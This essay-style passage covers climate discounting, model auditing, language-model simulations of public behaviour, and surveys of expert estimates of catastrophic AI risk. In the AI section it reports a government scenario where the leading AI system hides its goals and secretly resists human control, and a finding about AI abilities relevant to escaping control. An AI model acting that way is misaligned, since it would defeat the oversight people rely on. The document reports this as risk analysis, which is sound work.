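American regulators have used the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, to decide whether a rule on cars or power stations is worth its cost. A tonne emitted today does damage for centuries, so economists convert each future year's damage into a value today and add up the results:

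social cost = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the damage after one year, D₂ the damage after two, and r is the discount rate. For damage worth $100 a century from now, the rate matters enormously:

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $13.80 |
| 3% | $5.20 |
| 7% | $0.12 |

Climate measurements can't settle which discount rate is right. One approach bases the rate on the return on private investment, which can justify 7%. Twelve cents invested at 7% would grow to about $100 in a century, so spending more than 12 cents today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now looks wasteful. This argument is sound only if somebody invests the 12 cents and their descendants pay the victims.

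The other approach starts from ethics, and usually builds the rate from three numbers:

r = ρ + η × g

The first, ρ, is how much less a person's wellbeing counts merely because they live later. The growth rate of income per head is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. With ρ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at 2%, closer to the views of Stern's critic William Nordhaus, the rate is 5.5%. The $100 is worth $25 today at the first rate and 47 cents at the second.

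A government must also decide whose damage to count. The first official American figure, in 2010, was $21 for a tonne emitted that year, and it covered the whole world. The next table gives later figures for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 prices:

| Government | Discount rate | Damage counted | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| Trump, first term | 3% | United States | $7 |
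| Trump, first term | 7% | United States | $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 (Environmental Protection Agency) | 2% | Worldwide | $190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | – | – | No general official figure |

A rule that cost $60 for each tonne it prevented would pass the test at $190 and fail at every other figure in the table. Counting only American damage cut the estimate from $51 to $7 and the 7% rate cut it to $1, and neither required a change to the temperature projections.

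New climate and economic research explains part of the rise in the social cost of carbon under Biden. At a discount rate of 2.5%, it raised the estimate by 58%, from $76 in 2021 to $120 in 2023. Lowering the rate to 2% raised the estimate by another 58%, to $190. An official who reports only that the social cost of carbon rose from $51 to $190 hides how much of the change came from a decision about how much weight to give future generations.

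In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group that produced the estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it, which left no general official figure going into 2026. An effect without a dollar value can easily count as zero in a cost-benefit table, which is as much a value judgement as $190 but harder to see.

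Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020), in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling*, nevertheless consider discounting a success. Economists and philosophers still disagree about the rate, but modellers have learned from decades of argument to state it and test alternatives. Bistline et al. think there is much less awareness of how models treat rich and poor. A model that adds up dollars treats a $100 loss as equally bad for a farmer who earns $1,000 a year and a banker who earns $100,000. If η is 1, the farmer's loss should count a hundred times as much.

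### Can a modeller avoid value judgements?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that modellers can't leave such judgements to elected politicians. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more certainty that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

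An adviser who weighs the blame for a false alarm against the blame for a missed disaster reasons in the same way. If wrongly calling the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, the scientist should call it safe only if the probability that it is safe is above 99%. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 80%. The scientist can't choose either threshold without comparing the harms of the two errors.

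Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for others to act on. In one of his examples, a doctor might give a polio vaccine to children and a vet might give it to monkeys. The two uses call for different standards of proof, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe has made a decision that belongs to the doctor and the vet.

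Jeffrey's reply applies directly to budgeting. *Fiscal forecast errors* cites the argument that a biased forecast can be best for a government that would suffer more from one kind of error than the other. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. On Jeffrey's view, the forecasters should have published their honest estimate and left the finance minister to add a visible safety margin, whose size Parliament could then debate.

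Rudner had anticipated this kind of answer, objecting that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it, and he seems right. But scientists also have to make decisions when they calculate the 97%.

Heather Douglas made this case in 2000 with studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined liver slides from exposed rats disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose that of 50 rats, 10 clearly have tumours and another 10 are borderline. The tumour rate is 20% if the pathologist calls the borderline slides healthy and 40% if not, so any probability the scientist later reports depends on that choice. Calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison, while calling them tumours risks costly rules against a chemical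 that is less dangerous than it looks.

Modellers face the same problem when they drop a suspicious country from the data or stop looking for bugs. They can leave some of these choices to policy makers by reporting the result both ways, as Japan's earthquake committee did with its two ranges for the Nankai Trough, but they can't do this for hundreds of choices. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore a good rule for the few assumptions that change the result most, such as the discount rate, but impractical for the rest.

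### What the remedies catch

Someone first has to find those few assumptions, usually with a global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the uncertain inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the spread of results. Saltelli and colleagues list this first in their 2020 manifesto. They also ask modellers to avoid needless complexity, fit the model to its purpose, resist false precision and admit what they don't know.

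The evidence for the first request is good. Sensitivity analysis exposed the fivefold range in the irrigation projections and the three inputs that accounted for most of the variation in Imperial's Covid-19 model. The other requests rest on persuasive examples. Compliance is voluntary, and Saltelli and colleagues concede that modellers have not widely adopted the existing guidelines for modelling infectious diseases.

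Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to the people behind the model. Issues in Science and Technology sets out a checklist of seven rules, which the European Commission has taught to staff who assess new policies. An auditor asks who owns the model and what they stand to gain, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether anyone has inflated or hidden uncertainty to support a preferred policy. The timing of sensitivity tests also matters. Stern's team tested other discount rates only after Nordhaus had criticised the original ones, so readers could wonder whether the team had chosen those rates to get a large number.

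An audit can also help people who want no regulation, since any model has assumptions that a hostile lawyer can attack. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to favour studies whose underlying data were public. Critics objected that this would exclude important research on air pollution, because researchers can't publish patients' medical records. The agency adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court struck it down within weeks.

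British officials took a more bureaucratic route after a failed rail franchise award. In 2012 the Department for Transport awarded the West Coast main line to FirstGroup, and the existing operator, Virgin, went to court. Officials then found serious mistakes in how they had calculated the financial guarantee each bidder had to provide. They had used a model meant for another purpose and treated figures in 2010 prices as if they already included inflation. They had also used their own judgement to depart from the model's results, and had not treated the bidders consistently. The department cancelled the award at a cost of tens of millions of pounds.

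The Treasury reviewed the government's models and in 2015 published the first edition of *The AQuA Book*. *The AQuA Book* assigns commissioning, doing and checking an analysis to different people, with more checking where more is at stake. A competent checker would very probably have caught the inflation error. The handbook also makes the commissioner responsible for explaining what the analysis is for, which should help with badly chosen models. But all of these people may work for the same minister. If the minister wants to know only how high the sea wall should be, they can answer that question correctly without mentioning the option of moving the houses.

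Another remedy is to use several models, which works to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 10/√10, or about 3.2. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, it is:

10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 7.4

Even a thousand such models would not bring it below 7. British forecasters' common optimism about growth is an error of this kind.

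Climate policy has a similar problem. About 30 models that combine the economy, energy and climate fed into the IPCC's fifth assessment, but *Scenarios* describes the people who run them as a small and close-knit community. Many of the models calculate the cheapest path to a temperature target, and these paths tend to rely heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air later this century with technology that doesn't exist at scale.

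Discounting helps explain why. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions now costs $100 and removing a tonne in 45 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5%, the later removal costs only $33 in today's money, so the model relies on removal. At 1%, it costs $192, so the model cuts emissions now. Bistline and colleagues point out that the models behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming were not run with other discount rates. Agreement between those models is therefore weak evidence that relying on removal is wise.

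Open code and data are best at catching plain errors. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and politicians cited the work to argue for spending cuts. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. Their corrected average was 2.2% growth.

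The formula accounted for only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from missing years of data and a decision to weight every country equally, so that one terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 ordinary years in Britain. Anyone who could read the open spreadsheet could see that decision, but they couldn't tell from it which weighting was right.

Bistline and colleagues make the same point about energy models. A minister who downloads the code will find the discount rate set to 0.05, with no sign that philosophers have argued for decades about what it should be. The researchers recommend documents that non-specialists can follow, and results for a range of reasonable values. Openness can also create a new problem when the people being regulated read the code, as the dispute over American bank stress tests showed.

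These remedies do little about bias in the question put to the modellers or in the final summary, because officials usually control both. An agency could partly address this by publishing its request to the modellers next to their answer, so that readers would see that nobody had asked about moving the houses.

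## Can language models stand in for the public in a policy simulation?

Modellers misjudged how people would behave when they costed Britain's 50% tax rate, and probably again when they projected the Omicron wave. Some researchers now want to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict how people will react. These models often get the direction of a reaction right, but they understate how much people differ, and those differences can decide the outcome of a disaster.

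### From one profile to a crowd

In the invented city that is considering a ban on large gatherings, the modeller writes a profile for each of 1,000 simulated residents, such as a 34-year-old bus driver with two children who distrusts the council. A language model receives this profile and the text of the ban, and generates what the driver would do about a cousin's wedding with 80 guests. In more elaborate versions, the residents also exchange messages over several rounds, so rumours can spread. If 520 of the 1,000 obey the ban, the modeller can put 52% into the epidemic model in place of the assumed 50%.

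A profile can contain a few demographic facts or a real person's answers to hundreds of questions. Researchers call the more detailed kind a digital twin. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with launching the idea of prompting models with profiles, by showing that demographic prompts could reproduce aggregate patterns in American political surveys.

Economists had already simulated taxpayers with much simpler agents. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes how the AI Economist (2022) trained simulated workers and a tax-setting planner together using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Newer systems, including TaxAgent, replace those workers with language-model agents. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker has a written biography, sees an income before tax and decides how much to work, while a planner adjusts tax brackets, starting from the US federal ones.

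Conventional costings assume an elasticity of taxable income, while this method lets the elasticity change with the tax rates. But someone still has to compare the generated response with what real taxpayers do.

### Evacuating a graduation ceremony

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) gives the most detailed account of officials using such a simulation. The researchers worked with a university's emergency team for 16 months, mainly with five officials responsible for preparedness and crisis communication.

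The first version simulated 100 students who received a lockdown announcement and shared it online. The officials cared about misinformation but didn't trust the result, because they had nothing to compare it with when much of the real communication happens in private groups. They and the researchers switched to the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch how a crowd leaves a stadium.

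The officials started using the simulation once it had 3,000 agents and a realistic stadium. It showed that crowds heading for distant exits collided well before they reached the gates, and this helped the officials think about where to place volunteers. They showed recordings of the simulation to volunteers during training before the 2025 ceremony.

At the ceremony, more than half of the attendees were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. The simulation had left families out, and nobody had mentioned them in the first interviews. An official noticed the gap on seeing a version without them. Li and colleagues think one of the main benefits of an imperfect simulation is that experts who see something wrong will say what is missing.

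The final version had about 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, generated their decisions and messages, and ordinary rules moved them around the stadium. The researchers tested several changes to the evacuation plan. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%.

The officials adopted two of the three resulting proposals. They changed their guidance so that volunteers would direct both nearby and distant groups during a localized threat, and they wrote separate procedures for different emergencies. The third proposal, a new exit, went to a feasibility review.

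The simulation did influence policy, but that is weak evidence that it is accurate. The researchers added families to the simulation after watching the ceremony, and the officials then judged the new version by how well it matched that ceremony and their earlier experience. Nobody tested it on an event its designers had not seen. Li and colleagues never observed a real emergency, and did not test whether the new procedures make an evacuation safer.

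### How closely simulated answers match real ones

Language models are best at predicting whether an average will rise or fall. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

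Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three information campaigns change behaviour by 2, 4 and 6 points, and the predictions are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice too large. An official could still use these predictions to choose the best campaign. But if a simulation shows the ban on gatherings achieving 60% of its intended effect and it actually achieves 40%, the city will prepare 57 intensive-care beds and need 127. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found that language models overestimate effects.

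Peng and colleagues tested whether a detailed profile helps a language model answer as a particular person would. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 of those people and their twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

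| Information in the profile | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. They helped to rank people, for example by how much control they feel over their lives, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.2. The twins' average answer to a question typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that interviewing ten people would give roughly the same error. Adding more twins would not remove this error, because they all depend on the same language model and share its mistakes.

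The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it when real people did not, so a confusing evacuation order could look harmless in a simulation because every simulated resident interprets it correctly.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from a Pew Research Center study, reports that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A council that used such a survey to plan for different neighbourhoods could therefore overestimate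 the differences between them and underestimate the disagreement within each one.

Simulated respondents match real polls more closely on familiar questions than on new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the study through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Verasight's later *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data and averages of ordinary polls with the outcomes of 14 races. The typical error in the winning margin was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the poll averages.

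Newer models have not solved the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 of them, and the best scored 0.81 on its overall measure. A simple statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. According to the study, language models are still good enough for a pilot that needs only the direction of an effect. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 complete profiles and found substantial bias in its estimates of how people respond to opt-in and opt-out choices on organ donation and green energy.

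Training a model on human data may help more than giving it a longer profile. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. Their best model's predictions aligned 36% better with real answers in studies outside the training set. But *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) warns that results can depend strongly on what the profiles contain. A ministry therefore has to test the exact procedure it plans to use rather than rely on a model's general reputation.

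For some policies, a ministry can do without language models. The "digital twins" in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and Katz, 2026) are statistical predictions, based on the tax records of all American adults, of what people on a training programme would have earned without it. The paper validates the method against experiments. This is a much firmer basis for policy, but it needs records of people in similar circumstances, which a government seldom has for a new kind of emergency.

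### Preconditions or exploration?

Two papers for the same workshop in April 2026 draw different conclusions from these weaknesses. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that officials should meet three conditions before a simulation informs an important decision.

Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data may reflect discrimination, and if a stereotype enters the official record as a result, it can become the baseline for later models. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, compare the results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation.

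The third condition is accountability. The record should show who commissioned and validated the simulation and who chose its scenarios. The body that commissioned it should not control the validation. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and update simulation reports explaining how they built and tested the model, who should interpret it and how officials have used it.

They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation that shows where a crowd gets stuck can improve an evacuation plan, but it can also show an attacker where to strike.

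The graduation project supports the case for both participation and independent validation. Students could probably have told the designers at the first meeting that they would look for their parents, and an outside team might have insisted on testing the final version at another event. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat every difference between a simulation and a community's account as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about their own experience. Americans, for example, greatly underestimated how many of their tornado warnings were false alarms.

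Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, thinks much of the trouble comes from treating a simulation as a crystal ball. A policymaker who describes a housing rule and gets a fluent story about its effects will naturally ask whether the story is true. Chen would rather the policymaker vary the conditions many times and see what changes the result, much as Lempert and colleagues recommend for climate policy.

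Chen's model for this is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation. Schelling's simulated residents moved house if too few of their neighbours were like them. By changing that threshold, he showed that even mild preferences could produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods, so strong prejudice was not necessary. He could show this without predicting the future of any city.

Exploration is harder with language-model agents because their rules are hidden. A modeller can change Schelling's threshold from 30% to 40% and trace the effect, but rewriting an agent's profile may change the result for reasons that nobody can identify. *When Synthetic Users Fail* notes that even the order and labels of the possible answers can affect a language model's answer. Chen also points out that these models tend to produce likely outputs rather than unusual ones, and concedes that exploration can create false confidence.

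Chen is right that today's simulations are best used for exploration, but they still need validation unless officials can check the resulting ideas in some other way. Anybody could confirm the idea about the missing families by going to a graduation. The 23% saving from a new exit, however, is a prediction, and a university should meet Luo and colleagues' demand for independent validation before spending money because of it.

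### Why a rare disaster is the hardest case

Suppose the invented city publishes its projection of 272 intensive-care beds and wants to know how many of its million residents will rush to hospital with minor symptoms. Suppose also that each resident has a fear score, and that anyone who scores above 70 goes. If real scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 2.3% of residents, or 23,000 people, will go.

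Now suppose the simulated residents have the same average but a standard deviation of 6, because the language model makes them too alike. Only 0.04% of them, or about 430 people, score above 70, so the simulated crowd at the hospital is more than 50 times too small. A test that compared only average answers would not reveal the error, because the averages match.

Past disasters are a poor test of these simulations, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) simulated people's movements during the Covid-19 pandemic and beat a statistical baseline by 20.7%. The result is encouraging, but the test used only ten profiles on ten dates, and the pandemic is one of the most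 widely described events in history. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that its own tests on past data do not show that twins would work for future policies.

Waiting for new disasters to test a simulator takes too long. If one simulator puts the yearly chance of a deadly crowd panic at 2% and another puts it at 0.5%, thirty years without a panic would only slightly favour the lower estimate, because such a stretch has a 55% chance under the first estimate and an 86% chance under the second. If officials change the evacuation plan in the meantime, nobody will see what would have happened under the old one, which is why Luo and colleagues say ordinary accuracy tests do not work here.

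Li and colleagues describe how officials became willing to trust the simulation for bomb threats after seeing it match a routine exit. That match does not justify their trust, because the way people walk out after a ceremony shows a lot about aisles and gates but very little about what they would do if they were afraid.

Drills and false alarms would be better tests, especially if the researchers published their predictions beforehand. A drill can show whether volunteers follow the new guidance, but they know the danger isn't real. A false alarm that empties a stadium is closer to a real emergency, because the crowd briefly believes it is in danger.

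## How are governments told about severe risks from AI?

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale some researchers fear, so nobody has been able to test a model of one against a real event, as a university can do with a simulation of a crowd leaving a stadium. Governments instead hear about the most severe risks from advisers, who describe possible futures without saying how likely they are, and from researchers, who ask experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of disaster.

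### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five possible futures for British officials to use in planning. The office, which advises ministers on science, wrote them to update its 2023 scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences contain most harms |
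| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Mostly secure, with serious misuse |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Unemployment higher than in a recession | The leading system secretly resists human control |

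Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The Take-Off scenario scores 5 for capability and 1 for security. The scale is relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

For the 2023 set, the office took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. The new set keeps most of the same themes but adds Augmented Growth for balance. Because the office chose scenarios that differ in useful ways, their inclusion doesn't indicate how likely they are.

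The office wants each department to ask how these futures would affect its work. Suppose a ministry plans to retrain office workers to supervise AI. The plan does well in Augmented Growth, where people still oversee most tasks. In Transformation Economy, companies let AI run whole projects, and the new jobs are mostly in work that needs manual skill or human contact. The ministry might therefore train some people for care work as well. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

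The office says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its report. It also says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so probabilities for the five would not have to add up to 100%. But the report still contains some judgements about likelihood. The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely than the other scenarios. It also warns that AI "could" cause serious and potentially existential harm if governments don't intervene, but "could" is consistent with a chance of either 0.1% or 40%.

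A minister who reads five scenarios might give each a one in five chance, but nothing in the method supports that. Like the Bank of England's disorderly Brexit scenario, the Take-Off scenario requires several things to happen at once: very fast progress, an AI that hides its goals, and a race that leads people to trust it with critical systems.

Canada has used scenarios too. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarize in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

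### What job losses would do to tax revenue

A finance ministry needs monetary figures, which the scenarios don't provide. In Transformation Economy, revenue from wage taxes falls and welfare spending rises, but the narrative includes no figures for either change.

A rough costing could assume that 3 million British workers earning £40,000 lose their jobs to AI. Half find new work at £30,000 and half find none, in line with the re-employment rate in the Transformation Economy scenario. With income tax at 20% above £12,570, each re-employed worker pays £2,000 less a year and each unemployed worker pays £5,486 less. The Treasury loses about £11 billion a year before it pays any extra benefits. Taxes on company profits might normally recover part of this, but in the scenario most of the profits go abroad.

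As with the 50% tax rate, the tax rules are the reliable part of this calculation. The 3 million is a guess, and doubling it doubles the loss. The Government Office for Science says that the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute are analysing in more detail how automation affects productivity and growth.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, led more than 100 experts who reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry,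 Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

The experts describe several possible futures, much as the British scenarios do. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, they say AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", but they don't rank these outcomes by likelihood. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it.

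Governments' main difficulty is what Bengio's team calls the evidence dilemma. AI improves faster than evidence about its harms arrives, so a government that acts early may choose the wrong safeguard, and one that waits may act too late. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* reports the finding that AI systems did not yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control, but were improving in some of the relevant areas. It also mentions that tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in use, which makes a clean test result less reassuring.

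### How a survey produces a percentage

The best-known probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results. Each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", chosen at random:

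| What could cause this outcome? | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%.

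These numbers are the researchers' own judgments, whereas epidemic modellers can run a simulation 3,000 times and count the runs in which hospitals overflow. The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability in the table can't logically be higher than the first. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster feel more likely.

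Respondents also divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that AI able to outdo people at every task would one day exist. That assumption should, if anything, have raised the risk, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was only 9%. Wording affected estimates of timing just as much. Respondents expected such AI in 17 years when asked when it would have a 50% chance of existing, and in 34 years when given future years and asked for the probability in each.

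The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, found an even larger effect when it surveyed the public. Some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other respondents'. AI Impacts doubts in its *FAQ* that researchers would react so strongly, since someone who meant 0.0001% would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair point about the median, but giving AI researchers the same two versions would be a much better test.

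Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of very capable AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not due to worried researchers volunteering. It also suggests that 5% is the kind of number people give for anything they consider unlikely but possible.

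The answer can still depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was around 50%.

### Why experts and forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to get more considered estimates. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war or "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They explained their estimates in writing and tried to persuade one another.

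The organizers could not check in 2022 whether forecasts about 2100 were right, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate guesses about what other participants would predict. The second bonus rewards knowing the group's views, which is a poor measure of how well someone can predict the future.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either group's forecasts.

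The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried experts put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

A gap of that size can come from smaller disagreements that multiply. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if AI surpasses people, has goals that conflict with ours, and defeats every attempt to stop it. A worried expert might give these steps probabilities of 90%, 50% and 45%, which multiply to about 20%. A sceptic who gives them 50%, 8% and 3% arrives at 0.12%. They differ by less than a factor of two on the first step and by a factor of 15 on the last, so a useful discussion would focus mostly on whether people could stop such a system.

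Sceptics tend to start from how rarely predictions of disaster have come true, while worried experts start from what a very capable AI might do. Selection also played a part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, despite their technical knowledge, had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

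The tournament's short-term questions have not shown which group to believe. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and extending existing trends gave better forecasts than the typical participant did. Participants who did well on these questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly.

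### The newest estimates

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

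| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Because the table gives a separate probability for each case, readers can combine it with their own view of AI progress. If these were the only two possibilities and a minister gave the rapid one a 30% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

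The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI disasters at least as much as experts do, but doubt that they will be large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people.

Another study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. These estimates are far higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% for the same year, but the study uses a broader definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,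 or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Cybercrime reported to the FBI already cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than the death of a tenth of humanity.

Researchers can also misreport their own numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to predict what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress best described the world in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

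### Are these numbers worth publishing?

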